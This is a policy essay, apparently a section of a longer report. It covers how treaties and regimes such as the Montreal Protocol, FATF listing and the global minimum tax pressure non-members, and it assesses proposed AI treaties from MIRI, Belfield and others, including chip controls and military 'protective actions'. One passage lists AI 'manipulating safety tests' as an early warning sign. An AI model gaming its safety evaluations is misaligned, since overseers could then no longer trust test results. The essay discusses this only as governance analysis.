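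The Montreal Protocol had such a clause. To take effect, it needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986, according to a treaty note reproduced by Qanoon, a site that publishes Omani law. The consumption threshold meant that small countries could not have brought the treaty into force by themselves, however many ratified it. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after the first countries signed.

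In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019), Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the threshold as a way to get past the tipping point. They cite a 2015 study by Wagner, which found that some countries' early ratification of the protocol caused others to ratify.

Their model gives less reason to expect that tying trade to a public good will work again, because outsiders may retaliate. If non-parties can respond with their own tariffs, the link is more likely to leave everyone free-riding as before. Even where full membership remains possible, a country unsure of what the others will do is safer staying out. They also ran an experiment in which players voted on whether to link trade to the public good. When one vote was enough, groups tried the link more often but were less likely to end up cooperating. Groups did better overall when the link needed a majority large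 enough to pass the tipping point.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The ozone parties avoided this problem because the United States and Europe, whose markets everyone wanted access to, were on the same side from the start.

### From 24 countries to every country

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It had 163 parties by 1997, and the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009. It now has 198 parties, including the European Union. The OECD study says the trade limits sped up ratification, since each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. It credits the fund with bringing in India and China, after which almost every other country had good reason to join. But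 it also says nobody can separate the effects of the trade limits from those of the money.

Ozone depletion was an easier problem than most. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages, including a danger that people could understand (skin cancer), reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. For some influential states, cutting CFCs was worthwhile even if nobody else did. DuPont, the biggest American producer, announced in 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years, given the right incentives. A company that will soon have a substitute to sell has less reason to fight a ban, but no AI developer has a harmless substitute for frontier AI that it would prefer to sell.

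### The CFCs from eastern China

Once every country had joined, the next serious problem came from a party to the treaty. CFC-11, used mostly in insulating foam, should have been almost out of production everywhere by 2010. In May 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US government's atmospheric agency, NOAA, reported that its concentration in the air had been falling much more slowly since 2012 than it should have. They calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, probably because somebody was making it again.

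The news came so suddenly that it was not on the agenda when the parties met in Vienna that summer, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The atmosphere is not following protocol*. The countries that paid into the fund were especially alarmed because they thought they had already paid for a complete phase-out.

A second team, led by Matt Rigby and Sunyoung Park, found much of the source in 2019. Monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The team used weather models to trace the air back to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. The team could not find the rest, partly because large areas have no suitable station nearby.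 Investigators from an environmental group had meanwhile visited Chinese foam factories, whose managers said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

China's government at first questioned the scale of the problem, but it inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and promised more monitoring. These measures worked, and global emissions dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, while those from eastern China returned to roughly their level before the rise.

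The ban on trade with non-parties did not help here, because China was a party. Independent measurements revealed the illegal emissions, and pressure then worked on a government that had little to gain from protecting some foam makers. Even so, the emissions had continued for about five years before anyone reported them. The ozone layer can recover from such a delay, but the same delay might be too long for an AI treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophe.

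### A club that grades everyone

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) influences outsiders without a treaty. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, the Forty Recommendations. For example, these require governments to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

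Experts from other countries evaluate each country in turn. They examine its laws, visit to see whether officials apply them, and publish a report with ratings. A country that does badly usually gets about a year to fix the worst problems. If it fails but agrees to a plan, the FATF puts it on a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. To get off the list, the country must carry out nearly all the plan and let inspectors confirm this on a visit. The FATF updates its lists three times a year.

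The black list is for high-risk countries that have not done enough to fix their problems. North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on it at the end of 2025. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran, such as restricting business with their banks. It makes no such request for grey-listed countries and tells banks not to cut off whole groups of customers.

Nauru shows what this pressure can do to a small state. In the 1990s it licensed about 400 banks that had no real offices, and Russia's central bank estimated that $70 billion had passed through them in 1998. The FATF put Nauru on its first list, in 2000, and called for countermeasures the following year. Nauru abolished the banks and got off the list in 2005. All 23 countries and territories that the FATF listed in 2000 and 2001 were off the list by the end of 2006.

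### What a listing costs

Most of the cost of grey-listing comes from banks protecting themselves. A bank in a small country usually makes dollar payments through an account at a large foreign bank, called a correspondent. In 2012 the British bank HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion, partly for letting Mexican drug money through. If a correspondent earns $1 million a year from a small country, it has a financial reason to leave once staying adds more than about a 1-in-1,900 chance of a fine that size in a given year. A grey-listing can easily push the bank's estimate of the risk above that level.

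The size of the drop in inflows is less certain. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, gives the latest estimate. It combines quarterly data on bank transactions, capital flows and currency trading, and finds that inflows drop by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP in the period around a listing. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. It also compares the periods just before and just after the FATF publishes its decision and finds an immediate drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country leaves the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost money comes back, probably because banks are slow to reopen closed accounts.

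An International Monetary Fund study by Kida and Paetzold (2021) found an effect about three to six times as large. In 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, grey-listing was associated with an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP. Other studies have found little or no effect. Balakina and colleagues (2017) used annual data for 126 countries and found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' total claims. Collin and colleagues (2016) counted monthly payments in SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other instructions. Grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer.

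Some of this disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Lagarda and Verastegui try to isolate the effect of publishing the list and exclude what banks had already done during the evaluation, so their estimate should be smaller than the total effect. Kida and Paetzold's larger estimate may include damage from the weak institutions that got a country listed. The safest conclusion is that inflows fall modestly. Lagarda and Verastegui find this fall mainly in developing countries and in economies that are open to trade and foreign capital.

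None of these studies measures whether listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results are about market pressure and do not show that money laundering falls. A government can pass every law the FATF asks for and still have a lot of illicit money in its banks.

### Who ends up on the list

The FATF's critics say it punishes the wrong countries. In early 2024, 12 of the 21 grey-listed countries were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Many of these 12 pose little threat to the world's financial system. South Sudan, for example, was unlikely to meet the FATF's demands soon, because it lacked the security and working courts to enforce anti-money-laundering laws. Listing can also make it harder for migrants to send money home and push people towards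 cash or cryptocurrency, which are harder to monitor. South Africa is the only African country that belongs to the FATF in its own right, so most of the continent follows rules that others wrote.

Finance ministers from the member countries admitted in 2024 that the system was unfair to states with few resources, and the FATF changed its criteria that October. It now concentrates on its own members, most high-income countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion, twice the earlier threshold. It leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and gives any it does review two years to improve before it considers listing them. These criteria apply to the new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025 according to Lagarda and Verastegui. In February 2025 the FATF also changed its standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers, so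 that fewer poor people would lose access to a bank. Nigeria, South Africa, Mozambique and Burkina Faso left the grey list in October 2025, but they did so by completing their plans under the old rules. The new round will take about six years, so it is too early to know whether fewer poor countries will be listed.

Large countries have been safer from listing. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but through 2025 it had not put Russia on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. The FATF decides by consensus, and several members, including China and India, did not want to isolate Russia. The United States got the lowest possible rating in 2016 for failing to record who really owns companies, but it was never listed for it.

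### A task force for AI

Shlomit Wagman, who formerly chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants something similar for AI. Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model than nuclear arms control because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that is already global. Governments would agree on a few serious risks and turn them into criteria for judging results, since detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Panels of independent experts would assess states and companies. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and those that didn't would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but thinks restraint would last only with a wider coalition, such as the G20.

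In September, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she added a way to decide when developers should slow down. Governments would agree on early warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If these signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, developers would have to pause certain steps before reaching the dangerous capability. She accepts that verification will be imperfect, but wants cheating to carry a high enough risk of detection and serious enough consequences that obeying is the sensible choice.

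The plan's main attraction is speed. The FATF did not have to wait for 200 parliaments to ratify its rules, and it reaches countries that had no part in writing them. But its lists have force because thousands of banks have their own reasons to avoid a listed country. An AI version would need some other group of companies to react the same way.

Cloud companies and chipmakers are the obvious candidates, since a few of them control most of what a frontier project needs, but their incentives differ from those of banks. A correspondent bank can drop a poor country because it earns so little there, while a chip company with billions of dollars in orders from the Gulf would lobby to keep its customer off the list. The company would cut off listed countries only if its home government could fine it more for supplying them than it stood to earn. That depends mainly on the United States, where most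 of these companies are based.

Lenders may be a better fit. At the prices given earlier, the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $23 billion, which few developers could pay without borrowing. Banks already know how to refuse a listed country. Refusing loans would put pressure on the large hosts but do little about a project with 1,000 chips, which costs about $35 million and needs no loan.

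Customers could also apply the pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members require safety testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets. A company that depends on selling AI services would take that seriously. It would not deter a government that wants a model for its own army, or a group that hopes to get ahead by using superintelligence itself, because neither needs customers.

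FATF evaluations are also slow. Each country is evaluated only every several years, and it then has a year or more to improve before it can be listed. Wagman's warning signs are meant to work faster, but she does not explain how quickly her panels could judge a developer that kept its results secret. Partial enforcement is also more useful against money laundering than against an AI catastrophe. By a common UN estimate, authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money, and the system is still worth having, but a system that stopped only 1% of dangerous AI projects would do almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

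### Taxing profits that a haven leaves untaxed

The global minimum tax depends much less on how private companies react, because governments collect the money. In October 2021, 137 countries and territories agreed that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. No treaty obliges countries to apply the tax. Each country writes it into its own law, and the rules let one country collect the tax if another doesn't.

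Suppose a group makes €100 million in profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Ignoring a deduction for local wages and buildings, the group's tax is €10 million below the 15% minimum. The haven can collect that €10 million first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can. If that country hasn't adopted the rules either, the other participating countries where the group operates can divide the amount among themselves under the undertaxed profits rule.

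The participating countries divide the tax according to how many of the group's employees and how much of its physical assets each country has, with equal weight on each. If a country has 30% of the group's employees in participating countries and 50% of its physical assets there, its share is (30% + 50%)/2, or 40%, and it can collect €4 million of the €10 million due. The haven has not consented to the rule, but the rule imposes no obligation on it. The other countries are taxing a group that does business on their own territory.

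Staying outside therefore no longer helps a haven attract such a group, because the group pays the €10 million either way. The haven decides only who gets the money. Unlike the trade ban in Barrett's model, the tax rule affects a haven this way even if few other havens have joined, as long as the countries where the groups have their parent companies or operations take part.

Many havens responded by raising their own taxes on large multinationals. Bermuda, which had never taxed corporate profits, introduced a 15% tax on these companies from 2025. Barbados, the Bahamas, Jersey, Guernsey and the United Arab Emirates adopted top-up taxes. Some of these havens may spend part of the new revenue on subsidies to win the same companies back, so the competition has not disappeared.

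### The exception for American companies

The United States helped negotiate the minimum tax, but Congress never adopted it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. He objected in particular to foreign governments taxing American companies under the undertaxed profits rule. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes by up to 20 percentage points on investors and companies from countries that applied the rule. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the parts of the system the United States disliked most, and Congress dropped the proposed tax increase.

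On 5 January 2026 the wider group, by then 147 countries and territories, accepted the arrangement. Other countries can no longer collect the missing tax from a multinational with an American parent, whether through a parent company further down the chain or under the undertaxed profits rule. The stated reason is that the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is lower, at roughly 14%, and companies can average the taxes they pay in different countries, so a high bill in Germany can offset a tiny one in a haven. American multinationals still owe a haven's domestic top-up tax where it has one.

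This also reduces the pressure on havens. If Bermuda repealed its new tax, French and Japanese groups would save nothing, because other governments would collect the money, but American groups could now keep much of it. Bermuda would have to weigh the tax it collects today against the American business it might attract, much as it did before 2021.

This is the retaliation that Barrett and Dannenberg warned about. Bermuda, with about 64,000 people, could not threaten anyone and changed its law, while the United States threatened investors from every country that applied the rule and got an exemption for some of the largest companies in the world. Rules like these would probably work on an AI haven such as Barbados, especially if the United States helped enforce them. If the United States were the holdout, it could demand an exemption like the one it got on tax, which would cover the country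 with most of the world's AI chips.

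## Designs that limit AI in countries that do not join

Researchers have drafted several AI agreements that would limit AI even in countries that do not join. A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, so these designs mostly control what the parties do: which chips they sell to outsiders, which AI services they buy from outsiders, and what their citizens and companies may do abroad. Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted the most detailed of these agreements in November 2025.

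### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using the AI they already have. It would do this mainly by capping the number of operations a developer may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
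| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The cap is low. Training GPT-4 took more than 20 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious level because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same compute.

Inspectors can only enforce the cap if they know where the chips are. Each party would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster on its territory with more computing power than 16 H100s, put it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. (The five years given earlier for 16 chips assumed slower, more precise arithmetic.)

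The limit on further training would be much easier to break. At the same speed, somebody with an unregistered cluster of 16 chips could download an existing model and reach the limit of 10^23 operations after 73 days of training.

### Two versions of the council

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its limits on training and chips are nearly the same, but it would put different governments in charge.

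| | The book's draft | The later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Other parties | One vote each in a yearly conference that sets policy and the budget | No vote |
| Who pays | All parties, on a scale based on UN contributions | Council members only |
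| Medium-sized training runs | May go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |

The book's draft would let a majority of the council send inspectors to a suspicious site in China or the United States over that country's objection. The paper would require both countries to agree, so either could block an inspection on its own soil, although each would keep gathering intelligence on the other. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because AI changes quickly and fewer governments would have to agree to change the rules. They also expect the two countries to have an outsized say whatever the treaty says. The drawback is that a dispute between China and the United States could leave the council unable to decide anything.

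Scher and colleagues suggest modelling Taiwan's position under an AI treaty on its position on nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not recognised as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### Chips for members only

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to new hardware. A central agency would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Even members would find chipmaking machines harder to get, because the United States and China would both have to agree to every transfer. Otherwise, a country could join, build its own chip factories and then leave.

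The draft also restricts ordinary chips. The agency would have to authorise and track any sale by a party to an outsider of a chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That technology dates from around 2011, and the rule, read literally, covers the processors in most phones and laptops. A small country with no interest in AI might need the agency's permission to import parts for everyday electronics. This would put strong pressure on such countries to join, as the ozone treaty's trade limits did, but the agency would have to track billions of harmless chips.

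In a separate post about countries that stay outside, MIRI proposes rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and wealthier parties would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs. But none of the draft's 15 articles obliges anyone to provide these benefits, so a poor country would have to trust the founders or negotiate a firmer promise.

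The post also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement so that companies there could not undercut members. The draft mentions trade restrictions only as a response to dangerous AI development.

Countries outside the treaty could still rent chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off this access too. Allowing it seems wiser, because a country that can run useful models on members' chips has less reason to get its own.

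MIRI expects the chips that outsiders already own to matter less over time as they break down and become obsolete. But training a given model also takes less compute over time, which would reduce the effect of losing chips. If a country has 10,000 chips and a tenth of them fail each year, about 5,900 still work after five years. If the compute needed for a given model also fell by a tenth each year, those 5,900 could train everything that the original 10,000 could. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

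### Rules that follow people and companies

The draft bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect, and it forbids parties to help anyone else do such research. Helping includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing the research. MIRI interprets this as a duty that covers a party's citizens and companies wherever they are. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Any of these countries that had joined the treaty would have to stop its part of the work.

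The duty would matter most for data centres that American companies own abroad. If Malaysia stayed outside the agreement, an American cloud company would still break American law by letting a customer train a forbidden model there, but a Malaysian company with its own chips and staff could legally train one.

Individual researchers are harder to control, but there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. MIRI wants governments to warn researchers that they could face arrest for banned work abroad, to discourage those with sensitive knowledge from travelling to certain countries, and to pay for jobs in safer fields. The model for the last idea is the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists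 in peaceful work.

Paying all 5,000 people $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, less than 1% of what the five American cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026. A rich country outside the treaty could still offer a few dozen of the best researchers far more than $1 million a year. But accepting would be illegal, and many people would not want to become fugitives.

### How a party could leave

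A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let inspectors disable them. Otherwise a country could join, stock up on chips and leave.

The weakness is that this requires a government to cooperate just when it has decided to stop. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including off-switches that the United States and China would install in each other's data centres and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

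The four months' notice that Finke recommends would not be unusual, since about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in a sample he cites had shorter notice periods. His rule would let a departing country race to develop AI. MIRI's would be safer for the countries that stayed, because a departing country would lack the means to race. But Finke thinks governments prefer agreements they can realistically leave, especially when their view of AI may change quickly, so a strict exit rule could keep some of them from joining.

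### An agreement among chip suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement that, unlike MIRI's draft, could start without China. It needs the active participation of only a few suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet international safety standards. An agency modelled on the IAEA would write the standards and check which countries met them, and a country that later complied could buy chips again.

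The agreement would allow frontier AI, but Belfield wants governments to know about every frontier training run and to make sure that developers have assessed the risks and protected the model from theft. He expects the suppliers to cooperate partly because they would not want a "compute haven", his term for a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules, to undercut their companies and endanger their people. The agreement could have very wide coverage even with very few participants.

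His restrictions are also much narrower than MIRI's. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so nobody would have to track the chips in phones.

Belfield would introduce the agreement in four steps. First, a registry would record who owns each advanced chip, and reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Auditors would then check samples of chips and hold the last registered owner responsible for any missing ones. Next, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. Suppliers would cut off countries that had not joined only in the last step.

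One of the security features would check a chip's location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded question and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes five milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but could not make it seem closer.

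Another feature would limit how quickly chips can exchange data. Large training runs need very fast connections between chips, while running a finished model usually requires much slower connections. Suppliers could therefore sell chips with this limit to countries they did not trust, and those countries would get useful AI without being able to train a frontier model.

These features matter because the agency's inspectors would have no right to enter a country outside the agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which cites Belfield's agreement as a possible model for a treaty, describes a verification body with authority to inspect only in signatory states. However, chips that governments could not easily tamper with have yet to be developed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing them would take two to five years, and they knew of no significant progress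 when they wrote.

### Certifying countries

An older proposal would put pressure on outsiders through their exports. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggested an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, based on whether their governments properly supervised AI developers. Certified countries would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified ones. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a country would have to enforce this ban to keep its certificate, so members could not quietly trade with outsiders.

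GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the idea borrows from shipping and aviation. American aviation officials, for example, assess whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. When they downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States, however safe each airline was. Mexico changed its law and regained the top rating in September 2023, so pressure from one large market got results without a new treaty.

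A product made with the help of uncertified AI is harder to identify than a Mexican aircraft. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a pump. The parties to the ozone treaty gave up a similar ban on goods made with CFCs because tracing them would have cost too much. Certified countries could more easily refuse AI services from named companies, as MIRI proposes.

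Certification would also cover only civilian AI. A government that wanted a model for its army could ignore it.

### A treaty that pauses only dangerous models

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it, including during training. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to pause the model's development. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

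Governments might accept this more readily than a ban, because they would give up nothing until somebody found a danger. But the approach depends on tests, and the British institute has said that current evaluations can't certify that a model is safe. A developer could also have built something dangerous by the time a test revealed it.

The treaty does little about countries that do not join. Its sponsors say that the United States and China must join, and they consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising ways to attract other countries, but the treaty includes neither incentive. It would, however, require cloud companies in member countries to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers use, so a developer from outside could not secretly rent a large cluster there.

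### Which outsiders the designs would stop

| | A free-rider that wants to sell AI | A paid host | A state with its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Mostly, by denying it chips and customers | Mostly, by denying the developer chips, money and staff | Not without force |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Mostly, by denying it new chips | Mostly, by denying the developer new chips | Only slowly, as its chips age |
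| Certification | Partly, by denying it customers | Only if the developer needs customers in certified countries | No, if it wants AI for its own use |
| Conditional treaty | Hardly | Only if the developer rents its chips from a member | No |

These designs would work best against countries that host banned AI development for money. Tuvalu could sell a developer permission to train a banned model for a few million dollars, but the developer would still need chips. If the suppliers refused to ship them, it would hardly matter how many small governments were willing to sell permission, and the treaty's parties would not have to outbid developers in 150 countries.

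The host could still use smugglers, and small projects would be the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be very difficult.

A state that already has a large stock of chips can keep using them even if suppliers stop selling to it. MIRI says it is vital that such countries join, and proposes first offering them trade and technology. If that failed, its draft would allow "protective actions", ranging from sabotage to military strikes, against a state close to building superintelligence.

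### China's chips and falling requirements

China is the biggest problem for Belfield's design. He thinks his agency would probably start without China, because Beijing objects to American chip controls and Western governments fear Chinese espionage. But those controls already deny China the best chips, so the suppliers would have little left to threaten. They could only offer to resume sales if China proved that it met the standards. Belfield considers this offer an advantage over the present controls. Amodei and others who want to keep China behind would see it as giving up the lead.

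If China stayed outside the agreement, it could also sell chips to other outsiders. A small fraction of Huawei's production would fill a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, even though Huawei still produces far less computing power than Nvidia. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency in chips years if not decades away. For now China needs Huawei's chips at home, which probably protects the suppliers' position better than any rule. The problem mostly disappears under MIRI's draft, because China would be on the council and inspectors would monitor its factories.

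Efficiency gains could weaken all four designs. Belfield concedes that his design would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for huge clusters. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold efficiency gain each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, so the agency would have to lower the registration limit from 16 chips to one to keep the same protection. Soon afterwards it would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

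This is why MIRI would restrict research, although Scher and colleagues admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. They worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A similar discovery in a country outside the agreement could invalidate the agency's calculations with little warning.

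A research ban among the parties would slow progress elsewhere but not stop it. These designs therefore only delay that progress, and the delay is shorter if they start later.

### Activity that moves out of sight

Gomes objects that restrictions can push AI use to places where nobody is monitoring it. When people lose access to monitored services and have no good alternative, he expects them to turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and models they can run privately. He cites a case in which American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $35,000 each, that is roughly 4,600 chips.

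He also cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This is good evidence that people ignore bans on chatbots, which cost nothing and leave few traces, but it has little bearing on frontier training, which takes thousands of chips and months of electricity. The smuggling case is more relevant, but it doesn't show that controls made things worse, since without controls the buyers could have bought as many chips as they could afford.

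Gomes accepts that people evade restrictions much less when they have a legitimate alternative, such as a monitored cloud service with subsidised prices. MIRI's offer of shared compute would give members such an alternative, and supervised rental would do something similar for outsiders. A design that cut outsiders off completely would leave them without one and give them a stronger reason to build their own chips.

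### Resentment and the cost of joining

Belfield expects critics to call his agreement unfair, as they do the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as likely to resent losing chips. His agreement would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, since any country could qualify by meeting the standards, whereas India can never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it tested its bomb too late. In practice, few countries could afford frontier AI even with a certificate.

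MIRI's draft applies its limits more equally across countries but gives them a less equal say in the rules. The cap on training would apply to the United States and China as much as to Peru, but those two could amend the agreement by themselves and bind Peru without its consent. Some governments would surely find that hard to ratify. The If Anyone Builds It draft would be easier to defend in a parliament because it has an elected council and a yearly conference.

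Poor countries would pay very little in membership fees. Only council members fund the budget under MIRI's later draft. Each party pays under the earlier one, on a scale based on the UN's, where the minimum share is 0.001%, or $5,000 a year for an agency with an annual budget of $500 million.

The main expense is staff, because each party to MIRI's draft would need an agency that keeps in touch with its AI researchers and punishes those who do banned work. A country with no large clusters and a handful of researchers might manage this with a few officials. Certification could require much more, since a government would have to show that it could supervise developers even if the country had no developers. A country might then lose exports because it lacked regulators, much as poor countries have ended up on the money-laundering grey list.

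*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) recommends that an international body help governments meet the standards, so that weak regulation does not cut them off from advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a suggestion for regional safety institutes that would test models for countries without their own experts. Either approach would cost far less than building 150 separate regulators, and a certification scheme that included neither would be hard to justify.

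### Two countries first, or many

The designs also differ on who should start. MIRI wants the United States and China to begin and others to follow. In one path that Scher and colleagues sketch, the two governments first issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. They then tell each other every year about their most important AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs. Other countries can join these disclosures using the same forms. The two governments adopt the full agreement only after they have tested ways to check each other's chips.

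Belfield and Amodei would both start with American allies, with universal membership coming later, if at all. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate their rules and share chips with trusted partners.

The Toda Peace Institute argues for wide membership from the beginning, because inspectors need access wherever the risks are, not just where governments already trust one another, and because people are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. It wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI, and it wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to have a central part in setting the standards. Many of these are developing countries with weak hospitals and poorly defended networks. They would suffer from an accident in California or Beijing without having had a say in preventing it.

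The point about access is a good argument against a coalition that leaves out China, but a weaker one against a pact between the United States and China, because inspectors who could enter only those two countries' data centres would still see most of the world's AI compute. They would see less of it as other countries built large sites and as dangerous training came to need fewer chips.

The Toda Peace Institute notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was designed for rivals as well as friends. Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote the first version and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Other countries then won changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. This history supports starting with two countries and opening the text to negotiation before it is final. MIRI's draft would start with two countries but would not open the text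 to negotiation, because parties outside the council could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

Starting small is also faster. Two governments can agree on a training cap sooner than 190 can, and each year of delay leaves more chips to find. However, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could weaken the chip controls by continuing to sell, and the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia have or are building data centres that a displaced developer could use. If Washington and Beijing negotiated with these eight from the start, they would cover most of the danger while keeping the talks small. Most other countries could join later without adding much risk in the meantime, provided they could accept the terms.

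## Sanctions and force against states that never agreed

Refusing to sell chips has little effect on a country that already has them. For such cases, MIRI's draft would let a party take "protective actions", from hacking to bombing, against a state that never joined.

### From visa bans to air strikes

Article XII of the draft allows protective actions when there is credible evidence that a government or anyone else is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. Except in emergencies, the parties must first try milder measures, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a party may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips, disable its buildings or destroy its hardware by military force.

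A party may attack without asking the treaty's council first. It has to announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop, though it may delay the announcement for security reasons. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the attack afterwards.

The reasoning is that a single superintelligence built outside the treaty could be as deadly as a nuclear war. A footnote in the earlier If Anyone Builds It draft compares it to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Under that draft, a state that had lawfully withdrawn could still face protective actions.

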